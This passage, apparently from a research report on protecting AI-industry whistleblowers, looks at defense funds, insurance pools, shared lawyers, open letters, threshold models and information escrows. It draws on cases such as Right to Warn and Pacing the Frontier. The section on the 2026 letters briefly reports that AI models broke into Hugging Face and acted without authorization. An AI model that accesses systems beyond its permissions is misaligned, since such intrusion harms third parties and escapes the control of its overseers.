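| Proof of financial need | Not for whistleblowers | Case by case | Case by case |
| Payment before the cost arises | If necessary | Possible | Preferred |
| Typical grant | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| People helped | Unpublished | Unpublished | 79 in 2025 |

The Signals Network received 556 requests in 2025 and supported 79 people, about one in seven, according to its *Impact Report 2025* (2026). Only one of the 79 cases became public. The report doesn't say how many were in AI, but AIWI's *The Signals Network* says about a third of roughly 40 cases in one year were in tech.

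The budget for July 2025 to June 2026 allots $105,000 to the whistleblower protection program. That is about $1,300 for each of 79 people, though the periods don't quite match and some of the money may not go to grants. AIWI puts legal fees in retaliation cases at $20,000 to $200,000, so one expensive case could use up the whole amount. Staff salaries, including those of the in-house lawyers, come to $434,000. For most clients, the lawyers' time is probably worth more than any grant.

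Demand is also growing faster than funding. The Signals Network's *289% increase in 2025!* (2025) reports that the organization considered cutting its protection program and fund in mid-2025. Donors responded, but The Signals Network's *This is a wake up call* (2026) reports that another 220 people asked for help in the first three months of 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier.

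### Who ends up paying the lawyer

A fund can cover a lawyer's fees with a grant, but it can also refuse the grant or stop paying. Free counsel removes the need for a grant, but only a limited number of lawyers will work without pay. The Government Accountability Project, a US nonprofit, has provided free counsel for decades. According to the Tech Worker Handbook, its legal director, Tom Devine, has formally or informally assisted more than 7,000 people since 1979.

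Under a contingency fee, the client pays nothing unless the case wins money, and the lawyer then keeps a share. AIWI suggests this for clear cases of fraud against the government and for tips to the SEC, where whistleblowers can earn a reward. *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) reports that some of Psst.org's lawyers also work on contingency, for example when a company fires a worker for raising concerns internally. However, warning about a dangerous but legal model wins no money, and neither does defending an employee against a lawsuit, because the best outcome is that the employee owes nothing.

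A court or agency can also order the employer to pay the employee's lawyer. In 2021 OSHA ordered a subsidiary of the chemical company LyondellBasell to do so after it fired an account manager who had questioned its accounting. Orr & Reno's *Employers Beware* reports that the order included reinstatement and $518,189 in lost wages, along with benefits, interest, damages and lawyers' fees. Since this money comes only after a win, a defense fund could lend the employee the fees until then and be repaid from the award, so the same donation could help several people in turn.

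An **indemnity** is a promise by one party to pay another's legal costs or damages. The broadcaster CBS gave one to the tobacco scientist Jeffrey Wigand to cover a possible libel suit over his interview. A full indemnity would remove the engineer's fear of an $800,000 bill, as long as the party that gave it could pay. None of the three AI funds lists court-ordered damages among its covered expenses.

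Legal bills can be large even if nobody sues. Tyler Shultz worked at Theranos, a company that claimed to run many blood tests on a few drops of blood. He found that its results were unreliable, told management, and quit in 2014. He later spoke confidentially to a *Wall Street Journal* reporter. Theranos identified him as a likely source, and in 2015 its lawyers accused him of revealing trade secrets and pressed him to sign statements about his contacts with the reporter. He refused, and the company never sued, but his family still spent more than $400,000 on lawyers, twice the top of AIWI's range.

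Most people in their twenties could not have raised that money and might well have signed. A fund that reimburses expenses would have helped Shultz only if his lawyers had been willing to wait for payment. He now sits on the board of The Signals Network, which prefers to pay in advance.

### A pool that members pay for

AI staff could also insure one another. Suppose 200 employees of several companies form a pool, and each has a 1% chance in any year of facing a case that costs $500,000:

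*yearly dues per member = 1% × $500,000 = $5,000*

On average, the pool would fund two cases a year and pay out $1 million. If the cases are independent, there is a 13% chance of no cases in a given year and a 5% chance of five or more. A reserve of $2 million, enough for four cases, would therefore be sufficient in about 95% of years.

Coordinated disclosure removes that independence. If ten members sign one report and their employer retaliates against all of them, the pool owes $5 million, which is five years of dues. Ten or more independent cases would fall in the same year only about once in 25,000 years, but a coordinated disclosure could produce ten in the first year, when the pool has collected only $1 million and can pay $100,000 towards each $500,000 bill.

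The average cost need not rise. If one group of ten got into trouble every five years and nobody else ever did, the pool would still pay out an average of $1 million a year, but it would need a much larger reserve from the start. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", while the three accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Even a group of that size would strain the pool, since three $500,000 cases would cost it $1.5 million.

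Acting together reduces some costs. Ten people accused over the same report need much of the same legal research, so one team of lawyers might defend them all for $2 million instead of $5 million. The fund could also limit how much it owes over any single disclosure by recruiting from many companies, because few of its members would then be involved.

Donors could cover the rest. If members paid the first $2 million of a group's bills and donors guaranteed the next $3 million, a $5 million event every five years would cost the donors $600,000 a year on average and each member $2,000. This is probably a better use of donations than paying every small bill, because members can budget for those themselves.

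### Who joins, how they behave and who gives

The 1% figure depends on who joins. In Beri and Baker's thirty cases, employers unjustly dismissed 20–30% of the whistleblowers. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, covers up to 1,168 people who had sued firms for defrauding the US government, and more than a third of the cases involved a reported firing. Both samples lean towards serious disputes. If a quarter of those who speak out end up with an expensive case, a 1% yearly chance of such a case means that 4% of members speak out each year, or eight people out of 200, which is already a lot for ordinary staff.

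But people who are planning to disclose something have the most reason to join. If they were the only members and each had a 25% chance of a $500,000 case each year, annual dues would have to be $125,000. Insurers call this problem adverse selection. The people most likely to make claims join, dues rise and everyone else leaves. The usual remedy is a waiting period. A one-year wait would deny coverage to people who join the week before they go to a journalist, but also to an engineer who joins because their company plans to release a dangerous model next week. Signing up employees when they start work would be better, since few of them know anything worth disclosing yet.

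Such a pool would also need a membership list, which an employer would want to see. A donor-funded organization avoids this problem because nobody has to register until they need help.

Moral hazard is the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks. A member with full cover might skip a safe internal channel or hand over more documents than necessary. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work might make a weak complaint to call the dismissal retaliation. Such cases can be hard to tell apart from real retaliation. In January 2026, as Sayidali and colleagues recount, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. A pool would have to decide whether to pay long before a court settled such a dispute.

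A defense fund exists so that more people speak out, though an insurer would call some of that effect moral hazard. Its rules should discourage only careless disclosures. The fund could reasonably require members to get free legal advice before disclosing anything. Making them pay part of the bill would also encourage care, but even a tenth of a $500,000 bill is $50,000, which could deter someone with ordinary savings.

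The Signals Network lists the Future of Life Institute and the *New York Times* among its supporters in 2025, so an employer could claim that activists or the press paid for an accusation, even if neither donor interfered in the case. Donors also decide which subjects receive help. LASST's fund covers the safety of AI systems, so it might reject someone like Sofia Liguori, who objected to Google's military and government contracts.

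Relying on one donor is even riskier. Else (2024) reported in *New legal aid fund for sleuths* that an investor had pledged $1 million to defend science whistleblowers. That would pay for only two cases at $500,000 each, and any further money would depend on the investor. Publishing the list of donors and keeping them out of decisions on cases would answer much of the criticism, though the people running the fund may still choose cases they know donors will like, without being asked.

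### Sharing a lawyer

Ten insiders can save money by hiring one lawyer, but their interests may differ. One of them may have approved the safety test that the others call misleading. One may want their job back and a quiet settlement, while another wants a public trial. The company might offer to drop its claims against one person in return for evidence against the other nine.

US professional rules allow a lawyer to represent several people whose interests may conflict if the lawyer can still serve each of them properly and each gives informed written consent. Some conflicts are too serious for consent to resolve. If such a conflict emerges partway through the case, the lawyer may have to drop all the clients, who must then pay new lawyers to learn the case from the beginning. Joint clients also can't generally expect the lawyer to keep one person's secrets from the others, and if they later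 sue each other, they can't use attorney-client privilege to keep their conversations with that lawyer out of the lawsuit.

A joint settlement needs the signed consent of every client, after each has learned what the others will receive. This protects the weakest member from a deal made by the rest, but it also lets one person hold up an offer that covers the whole group.

When a fund pays a client's lawyer, the client must give informed consent, and the fund must not interfere with the lawyer's judgment or receive confidential information without the client's permission. A fund can still exert pressure by declining to pay for the next stage. LASST, for example, also brings lawsuits intended to have a wider effect, so it may value a public ruling more than a frightened client does. The client and the fund should confirm in advance that the client decides whether to accept a settlement offer,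 as the rules require, and agree on what happens to the money if the fund disagrees.

Attorney-client privilege prevents a court from forcing a lawyer or client to reveal their confidential communications about legal advice. The Signals Network extends this privilege to clients who seek legal advice and describes other information it receives as confidential. But a court can order an organization to hand over confidential material that isn't privileged, and a grant application explaining what the engineer disclosed, and to whom, would be very useful to the employer. AIWI advises people who already have a lawyer to let the lawyer approach the fund.

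Sharing a privileged memo with an outsider normally ends the privilege. If each insider has a separate lawyer, the lawyers can sign a common-interest agreement, which preserves the privilege when they exchange memos and drafts about a legal interest their clients share.

The agreement doesn't make an ordinary conversation privileged, so a court can generally still obtain a group chat among ten engineers, even if all ten have lawyers. A plan to win over the press probably doesn't count as a shared legal interest. New York also requires a lawsuit to be under way or reasonably expected, so early preparations may not be protected. Privilege never covers the facts themselves, so a court can still ask the engineer what the test showed.

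A sensible compromise is for one legal team to do the work everyone needs, while each member gets a few hours with an independent lawyer before joining and again before settling. A fund that pays only for the shared team saves some money, but its members have no independent lawyer to tell them if the group's plan is bad for them.

### Three engineers and their professional society

In the early 1970s, three engineers tried to share these risks while working on Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), a new rail system around San Francisco. Holger Hjortsvang, Robert Bruder and Max Blankenzee doubted the safety of the automatic train control system and the way BART was testing it. When managers did not act on their warnings, the three took their concerns to Daniel Helix, a board member, and an outside consultant wrote a report that supported them. Helix brought the matter to the other directors and the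 press. The board backed management, and BART fired all three in March 1972.

BART opened that September. Three weeks later, a fault in the control system sent a train off the end of the track at Fremont, injuring several people. The accident helped vindicate the engineers, but they did not get their jobs back. They had trouble finding other work and sued BART for $875,000.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, filed a brief in the case arguing that an engineer's employment contract includes an implied duty to protect the public, so an employer should not be able to fire engineers for doing so. No court ruled on this argument, because the three engineers settled in 1975 for $75,000. Their lawyers took 40%, which left an average of $15,000 each.

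The engineers had a particular reason to settle. They had denied being involved when managers first asked who had gone to Helix, and their lawyers feared that a jury would hold the denials against them. For very little money, a defense fund could have paid for a lawyer at the start, who might have told them to refuse to answer instead of lying.

The society's brief was still unusual help, because three unemployed engineers could hardly have developed its legal argument alone. In 1978 the IEEE created a committee that could support members who got in trouble for following its code of ethics and discipline members who broke it. An early case involved Virginia Edgerton, whom New York City had dismissed after she warned that a new computer program could slow the dispatch of police cars. The IEEE found that she had acted properly but could not make the city rehire her.

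The support then shrank. The IEEE opened an ethics hotline in 1996, suspended it within about a year, and later stopped its ethics committee from advising individual members. Its leaders worried about legal liability, among other things. An IEEE society still gives an award for service in the public interest, which the BART engineers received in 1978. An award may help a whistleblower's reputation, but it comes too late to pay for a lawyer. It is also awkward for a professional society to run a defense fund, because its members include managers at the companies that whistleblowers accuse.

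### Replacing a salary

The best evidence on income comes from US unemployment benefits. *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* (Heese and Perez-Cavazos, 2021) uses large increases in these benefits to test whether employees report more when losing a job costs them less. It measures reporting by the number of safety complaints that employees at each workplace made to the regulator. Comparing reporting before and after a large increase is more convincing than simply comparing states with high and low benefits, because those states differ in many other ways.

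When benefits rose, complaints rose too, along with the violations regulators found and the penalties they imposed. This suggests that the extra complaints weren't mainly false alarms. The effect was concentrated in firms with worse employee relations and weaker internal controls, where retaliation is more likely, which supports the idea that the benefits worked by making retaliation less frightening.

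*Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, a systematic review, lists fifteen studies that linked personal consequences, such as losing money or a job, to a weaker intention to report. Another study in the review found that monetary losses discouraged people more than gains encouraged them. Intentions stated in a survey are not the same as actual reports, but if that finding is right, replacing a dollar of lost pay may encourage reporting more than offering a dollar of reward.

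Income support may also help people act together. Equitable Growth's *Labor organizations and Unemployment Insurance* reports that, in a spring 2020 survey of essential workers, those with greater access to unemployment benefits felt more comfortable joining colleagues to demand better safety standards. Feeling comfortable is weak evidence that they would act, and workers with better access may differ in other ways.

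These results don't transfer easily to AI companies. California pays at most $450 a week in unemployment benefits, normally for up to 26 weeks, which comes to $11,700. That would replace about 3% of the $400,000 of income that the engineer in the invented example stands to lose. For a warehouse worker, the same payment could be enough to keep paying the rent.

States generally deny unemployment benefits to people fired for misconduct, and an employer may well describe a leak as misconduct. Moynihan's *Why Your Boss Can Block Your Unemployment Benefits* describes research in which workers whose employers contested their claims were 51% less likely to receive benefits. But 36% of workers with contested claims eventually received benefits, so applying is still worthwhile.

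A **mutual-aid fund** pools money from workers or supporters to cover the living costs of people who lose income. Union strike funds work the same way. The Coworker Solidarity Fund, run by the labor nonprofit Coworker.org, gives stipends to tech workers who organize or speak up at work. Each stipend is a few thousand dollars, which can cover a month or two of rent but not replace an engineer's salary.

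A fund for AI staff could aim for something in between, such as $10,000 a month for six months. Supporting ten people would cost $600,000, less than the $856,000 that The Signals Network takes in for all its work in a year. Many well-paid researchers have enough savings to manage without this help, so the fund should probably favor junior staff and contractors. Money would not solve the visa problem for foreign staff on an H-1B, who generally have 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country.

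### Replacing shares

Replacing equity is much more expensive. If a company canceled $1.2 million in shares for each of ten employees, a fund would need $12 million, which is fourteen times The Signals Network's yearly revenue. Daniel Kokotajlo alone had nearly $2 million at stake. If a pool had 200 members, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $2 million, it would have to charge each member $20,000 a year, on top of the dues for legal costs.

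The shares are also hard to value. A private company's shares have no daily market price, and employees often hold them because they expect the value to multiply. A fund that pays a whistleblower today's estimated value may leave them far poorer than colleagues who stayed silent, but if it promises to match future growth, it can't predict how much it will owe.

A guarantee might cost less than these figures suggest, because a company that threatens to cancel shares doesn't always do it. OpenAI backed down, so a guarantee for Kokotajlo would have paid out nothing and still spared his family the fear of losing most of its wealth. But a donor can't count on a company backing down, and a company might even find it easier to cancel the shares if it knew someone else would make up the loss, since fewer people would be outraged.

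In the invented example, the engineer's expected cost of speaking out was $720,000. A fund that paid all legal bills, damages and lost income would reduce it to $552,000. The remaining $552,000 comes from lost shares and harm to the engineer's later career. Donors would get more from their money by covering the bills that could bankrupt someone. A contract that forbids the company to cancel vested shares protects equity better than a fund does, and the fund would pay only the fee of the lawyer who negotiates it.

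## Open letters and joint complaints

A defense fund pays only after a dispute has begun. An open letter or a joint complaint may prevent the dispute, because a company can't punish ten people as easily as one. But each of the ten may wait for the others to sign first.

### Who signs first

Suppose a company would punish one signer of a letter, picked at random, and that this would cost the person $1.2 million, the average loss for the engineer in the invented example once identified. Someone who signs alone would lose the full $1.2 million. With three signers, the expected cost to each is $400,000, and with ten it is $120,000. An engineer willing to accept an expected cost of $400,000 will sign once two others have, so the engineer's *threshold* is two.

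The first signer bears the most risk because they can't know whether anyone will follow. If nine colleagues join the next day, the first signer is as safe as the others, but the company may act before then.

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter used thresholds to explain why some crowds riot and others don't. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person joins in, and the same reasoning applies to letters. If ten colleagues have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the person with threshold 0 signs alone. That is enough for the person with threshold 1, two signatures are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have signed.

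If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still signs, but everyone else wants at least two signatures, so the letter goes out with only one. The two groups are nearly identical, with average thresholds of 4.5 and 4.6, yet a manager who sees one signature could easily conclude that nobody else is worried.

A **conditional pledge** solves this problem. People give their names to someone they trust, who publishes them only if enough others join. In the second group, the three people with thresholds of 0, 2 and 2 could pledge to sign if there are at least three signers. Their names appear together, so nobody has to go first. The other seven can then sign without a pledge, starting with the person with threshold 3, then the person with threshold 4, and so on until all ten have signed.

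A low minimum is therefore often better than an ambitious one. If the organizers had insisted on ten names, a single refusal would have stopped the letter. A small pledge also means that fewer people know about the plan before it is public. The main danger is that the list leaks before the pledge reaches its minimum, because it would tell the employer exactly who is most worried. An outsider should hold it and delete it if the pledge fails. (Some services apply the same idea to whole reports, which they keep sealed until a matching one arrives.)

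An offer of jobs from outside can also make the whole staff more willing to sign. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered a job to anyone who wanted one, so signers had little reason to fear losing their income. According to Fortune (2023), the threat forced the board to back down. But the signers were defending a popular chief executive and the value of their own shares. An engineer trying to stop a release is less likely to get such an offer, particularly from a rival planning a similar release.

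Thresholds matter less if people already know how many colleagues agree with them. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence letter from 2023, was partly meant to create this "common knowledge" among experts who worried about extinction but found it hard to say so.

### Opinions and secrets

Signing a letter of opinion carries fairly little legal risk. Signing breaks no contract unless a non-disparagement clause forbids it, and US libel law generally doesn't cover pure opinion. An employer could still fire the signers unless a statute prevents that, as US labor law does for some petitions about working conditions.

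A joint disclosure of confidential facts is much riskier. Everyone who signs may be breaching an NDA, including people who joined late and never saw the evidence. Adding signers doesn't excuse the breach, and the company can choose which of them to sue. Legal protection depends more on who receives the disclosure than on how many people sign it. Ten engineers who posted the bioweapon results online would each face roughly the same legal risk as one who posted them alone. If they sent the results to California's Attorney General instead, SB 53 would probably protect those responsible for safety.

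A group can reduce its risk by publishing only its opinion, which may attract many signers, and sending the facts confidentially to officials, with only people who have firsthand knowledge as witnesses.

### Right to Warn and the OpenAI brief

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after OpenAI gave up its exit agreements. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

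1. not to enforce non-disparagement terms against criticism about risk, or use vested equity to punish it;
2. to set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
3. to let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

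The fourth goes further than any US law covering AI staff. In return, the signers accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should try it first.

Seven of the thirteen signatories gave their names and six were anonymous. Of the five who still worked at an AI company, the four at OpenAI were anonymous and the one at Google DeepMind gave a name. Six of the eight former employees signed by name, as expected under the threshold model, since a company can't fire people who have already left.

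William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, signed an exit agreement to keep the right to sell his shares. He told TIME that he might lose access to equity worth millions by giving an interview, even though OpenAI had said it did not intend to enforce the agreement.

The letter revealed no secrets, and its immediate effect was small. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial. The company had already dropped the threat to equity, so the letter did not cause that change. The anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires resembles part of the letter's second demand, but that law came more than a year later and had many other supporters.

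Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected that safety work depends on colleagues trusting one another to keep confidences, and called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation". This is a reasonable worry about the fourth demand, since people may stop speaking candidly in meetings if they fear their remarks will end up in a newspaper. It is a weaker objection to the other three demands, which mostly concern criticism and confidential channels.

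Four of the named signers acted jointly again in April 2025, when twelve former OpenAI employees, all giving their names, asked a judge for permission to file a brief supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk was suing over OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, as Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*. The former employees argued that taking control away from OpenAI's nonprofit would "fundamentally violate its mission", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025).

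The brief was riskier than Right to Warn because it drew on the signers' experience inside the company. According to The Decoder, one signer, Todor Markov, alleged that Altman had misled employees about the confidentiality agreements. But making such a claim in a court filing is relatively safe, because statements there are generally immune from libel suits. The group also shared lawyers. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the motion, and Eugene Volokh, an expert on free speech, also appeared for them, according to the forum post *11 former OpenAI employees filed an amicus brief*.

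Less than two weeks later, Lessig and others published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, and sent it to the nonprofit's board, according to Fortune. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The company attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The twelve former employees probably helped, but unlike the attorneys general, they could not have blocked the plan.

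### Six researchers at Meta

In September 2025 six current and former Meta researchers jointly disclosed confidential information to Congress, the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission. They said Meta had deleted or doctored research on harm to children using its virtual reality headsets and other products. According to Whistleblower Aid (2025), the nonprofit that represented all six, the harm included grooming, sexual harassment and violence, and some of the children were 10 or younger. The researchers also alleged that Meta's lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive studies, according to The Star's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025).

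The six whistleblowers supplied sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing the day after Whistleblower Aid announced the disclosure, but only two of the six, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified. Bloomberg Government's *Meta ‘Consistently’ Ignores Child Safety, Whistleblowers Testify* (2025) reported that both had already left Meta, Savage in 2023 and Sattizahn in 2024. The group could therefore give Congress evidence from current staff without asking them to appear on television.

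A Meta spokesperson said the researchers had "stitched together" the evidence to fit a false narrative. In written answers to the Senate, Sattizahn (2025) replied that the six had worked across Meta's hardware and software and had seen the same pattern firsthand over nearly a decade. This answer is persuasive because the six had worked on different products, and a single researcher could not have given it.

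The disclosure quickly brought public attention, but a hearing can't make a company change its research practices. The case is also a poor test of whether acting as a larger group prevents retaliation. The public witnesses had already left the company, and the group had a lawyer and had chosen official recipients, so the six might have been fairly safe even if there had been only two of them.

### Two letters in 2026

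On 27 April 2026, Google staff sent their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a petition against classified work for the Pentagon. It had more than 580 signatures at first and soon passed 600. The signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, and a third of them asked for anonymity, fearing retaliation, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

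The petition revealed nothing secret, because the press had already reported the negotiations. The staff mainly argued that classified networks have no connection to the internet, so Google could not see how the military used its models or enforce any limits. They also wanted Google to disclose its existing defense contracts and create a permanent ethics board that included employees, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026).

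None of this stopped the deal. The petition may have come too late, since news that Google had signed came the next day. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the company's military work in an internal memo.

A similar petition had succeeded eight years earlier. About 4,000 Google employees signed a protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and at least twelve resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, though it withdrew that promise in 2025. The Next Web points out that Maven was worth a few million dollars, while the classified market in 2026 was worth tens of billions. The Pentagon had also just blacklisted Anthropic for insisting on restrictions. The smaller number of signers in 2026 may have mattered,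 but Google had so much more to lose by giving in that even 4,000 might have failed.

The best-known signer, Sofia Liguori, criticized the company by name in the press at the time and kept her job until she resigned in October. Other researchers left or were preparing to leave, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), which relays a BBC report.

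Liguori also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a much larger letter that employees of rival AI companies published on 28 July 2026. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which alarmed many staff.

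*Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the letter's first-day list, has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total later reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

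Almost a quarter of the signers withheld their names, which is surprising given how much support they had from management. Some may have feared future employers or online abuse more than they feared their managers.

The letter was also an attempt to solve a threshold problem among companies. Each would lose ground by slowing down alone. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. If no company is willing to slow down first, none will. An agreement with outside verification would work like a conditional pledge.

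Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later took steps to pause some training, partly in response to such concerns. But both companies were also investigating incidents in which their models had acted without authorization, and Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI's pause, so the breach is the more likely cause. The letter's clearest achievement was showing how many people inside the companies wanted the option to slow down.

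### Pressure without a letter

OpenAI's staff also got the company's president, Greg Brockman, to back out of a second $25 million political donation, apparently without a public petition. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports pro-AI candidates for Congress, and the fund expected another $25 million in early 2026. OpenAI employees criticized the donations as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

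*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor article based on internal Slack messages, reports that on 1 June Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, showed staff a draft blog post about the issue. OpenAI then stated publicly that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days after that post, Greg Brockman, the company's president, told staff on Slack that he felt terrible about the distraction and had no plans to donate more. In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival fund, the Guardrails Alliance.

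Semafor's headline credits the employees. The Guardrails Alliance, which has its own reasons to advertise a victory, more cautiously credits pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. The second donation was already late by June, so Brockman may have had doubts before the blog post. Still, an apology to staff is good evidence that their opinion mattered.

The employees had unusual bargaining power. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reports that competition for elite researchers has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that these researchers often have considerable freedom to speak publicly. A junior contractor has neither advantage. OpenAI could also meet the demand at little cost, since the money was Brockman's own. Those who anonymously passed the Slack messages to reporters probably took the most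 legal risk.

### Is there safety in numbers?

| Case | People | Anonymous | Confidential facts revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn, 2024 | 13 | 6 | None |
| *Musk v. OpenAI* brief, 2025 | 12 | 0 | Some accounts of life inside the company |
| Meta disclosure, 2025 | 6 | 4 did not testify publicly | Many, to government |
| Google petition, 2026 | Over 600 | About a third | None |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | 1,134 on the first day | 267 | None |
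| Pressure on Brockman, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Leaked Slack messages |

No company is publicly known to have fired anyone for taking part in these six actions. The 2026 list shows Daniel Ziegler, who signed Right to Warn, and Markov, who signed the court brief, working at Anthropic. The DeepMind researcher who signed Right to Warn by name was still at Google. Even Achiam, who had criticized the 2024 letter, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. So signing doesn't automatically lead to blacklisting, at least when a rival company shares the signer's concerns.

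But this record is weak evidence about whether a group protects people who reveal secrets. Only five of Right to Warn's signers were current employees. Even if each had faced a 45% chance of dismissal, independently of the others, there would have been a 5% chance that all five kept their jobs. Four of them signed anonymously, so their employer may never have known who they were. Far more current employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but companies rarely punish staff for signing a letter that the chief executive has signed.

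None of the six cases is a proper test, because none has current employees who publicly put their names to confidential facts. The Meta researchers came closest, but the current employees among them did not take part in the hearing. A small group does not necessarily deter a company from dismissing employees either, as when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

A company can also punish selectively. If it picks one of ten signers at random, each has a 10% chance of being the target. If it always picks the organizer, the organizer's risk stays at 100% however many people sign, and the other nine face no risk. About 20,000 Google employees walked out in November 2018 over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Within months, two of the organizers, Claire Stapleton and Meredith Whittaker, said Google had retaliated by changing their jobs. Google denied retaliating,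 and both women left in 2019.

Listing names alphabetically, as the Right to Warn signers did, makes the organizer a little harder to spot. Having a former employee organize is better still, since someone has to approach colleagues before there is a letter to sign. A defense fund with little money might reasonably help organizers first.

Anonymity offers little protection in small teams. When one of six readers of a safety evaluation leaks it, the company has a one in six chance of guessing the source. If four of the six sign an anonymous letter that identifies their team, each team member has a two in three chance of being a signer. More anonymous signers increase suspicion of everyone on the team, including the two who refused. Each named signer also leaves fewer suspects for the anonymous signatures. Right to Warn's anonymous signers identified only their employer. At a company with 1,000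 staff, four anonymous signers would leave each person with a 0.4% chance of being one of them.

Another weakness of large letters is that their wording has to suit every signer. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises *Pacing the Frontier* for saying about as much as it could without losing important signers. He also quotes the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who thinks the letter still played down the danger. Soares argues that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and its engineers would not begin a statement by promising better commutes.

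Both have a point. The letter's wording let people with very different views sign. One OpenAI researcher wrote that humanity has to coordinate a slowdown to survive, while another opposes stopping. The Decoder also notes that the signers disagree. A senator who reads the letter learns that more than a thousand insiders want the tools for a slowdown, but not how many would use them now.

Organizers could find out which wording people will accept by asking them to pledge to several versions of a letter. If 1,000 employees would sign a request for better tools and 150 would also sign a call for an immediate pause, the organizers could publish both lists. With an ordinary letter they have to guess, and they will usually choose weak wording because a strong letter with few signatures exposes everyone who signed it.

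## Holding reports until others come forward

The organizer of an open letter has to approach colleagues before anyone has signed, and any of them might tell a manager. An **information escrow** removes the need for an organizer. It is a trusted party that keeps a report sealed until a set condition is met, such as the arrival of a second matching report. It resembles the conditional pledges behind some open letters, but depositors submit a full account and don't need to know whether anyone else has something to report.

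### Deposit, match and release

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) describes an escrow for reports of sexual harassment at universities and suggests extending the design to whistleblowing. A student writes an account of what a professor did and deposits it. The escrow seals the account and checks whether anyone else has accused the same professor. Once it holds a set number of reports about that professor, it forwards them all to the university together. Until then, neither the professor nor the university learns that any report exists.

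Depositors don't know whether they are the first. They do know that the escrow will never forward their report alone unless they ask it to. Investigators benefit too, because a later depositor can't have copied a report that nobody has seen. A deposit also preserves a dated account, which is better evidence than a memory several years old. (The accused has no such record, so Ayres and Unkovic would let people who fear a false accusation deposit their own version of events.)

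Depositors could forward their own report at any time but could not withdraw it for the first year or two. Otherwise people might deposit a report briefly just to find out whether another was waiting. Ayres and Unkovic also prefer automatic forwarding to letting matched depositors decide whether to proceed. Each depositor gives up the chance to back out and in return knows that the others can't back out either.

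The escrow would keep some discretion to decide which reports match. A student who reports that a professor demanded sex for a grade gets little support from another who reports the same professor's crude jokes. If the escrow forwarded both reports, the first student would be almost as exposed as a student who complained alone.

The main drawback is that many reports are never matched. Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university with and without an escrow, using guesses gathered informally from professors and students. The escrow raised the chance that a harassing professor would face an investigation from 27.3% to 31.2%. But about 74% of reports were never released when release required two reports, and 97% when it required three.

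The benefit also depended on most victims otherwise staying silent. When the simulation assumed that 70% of victims would complain directly, instead of 10%, the escrow slightly reduced the chance of an investigation, because some victims deposited a report instead of complaining. The inputs are too rough for the exact figures to mean much, but an escrow seems most useful where people rarely report and several of them know about the same wrongdoing.

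### A report to Callisto

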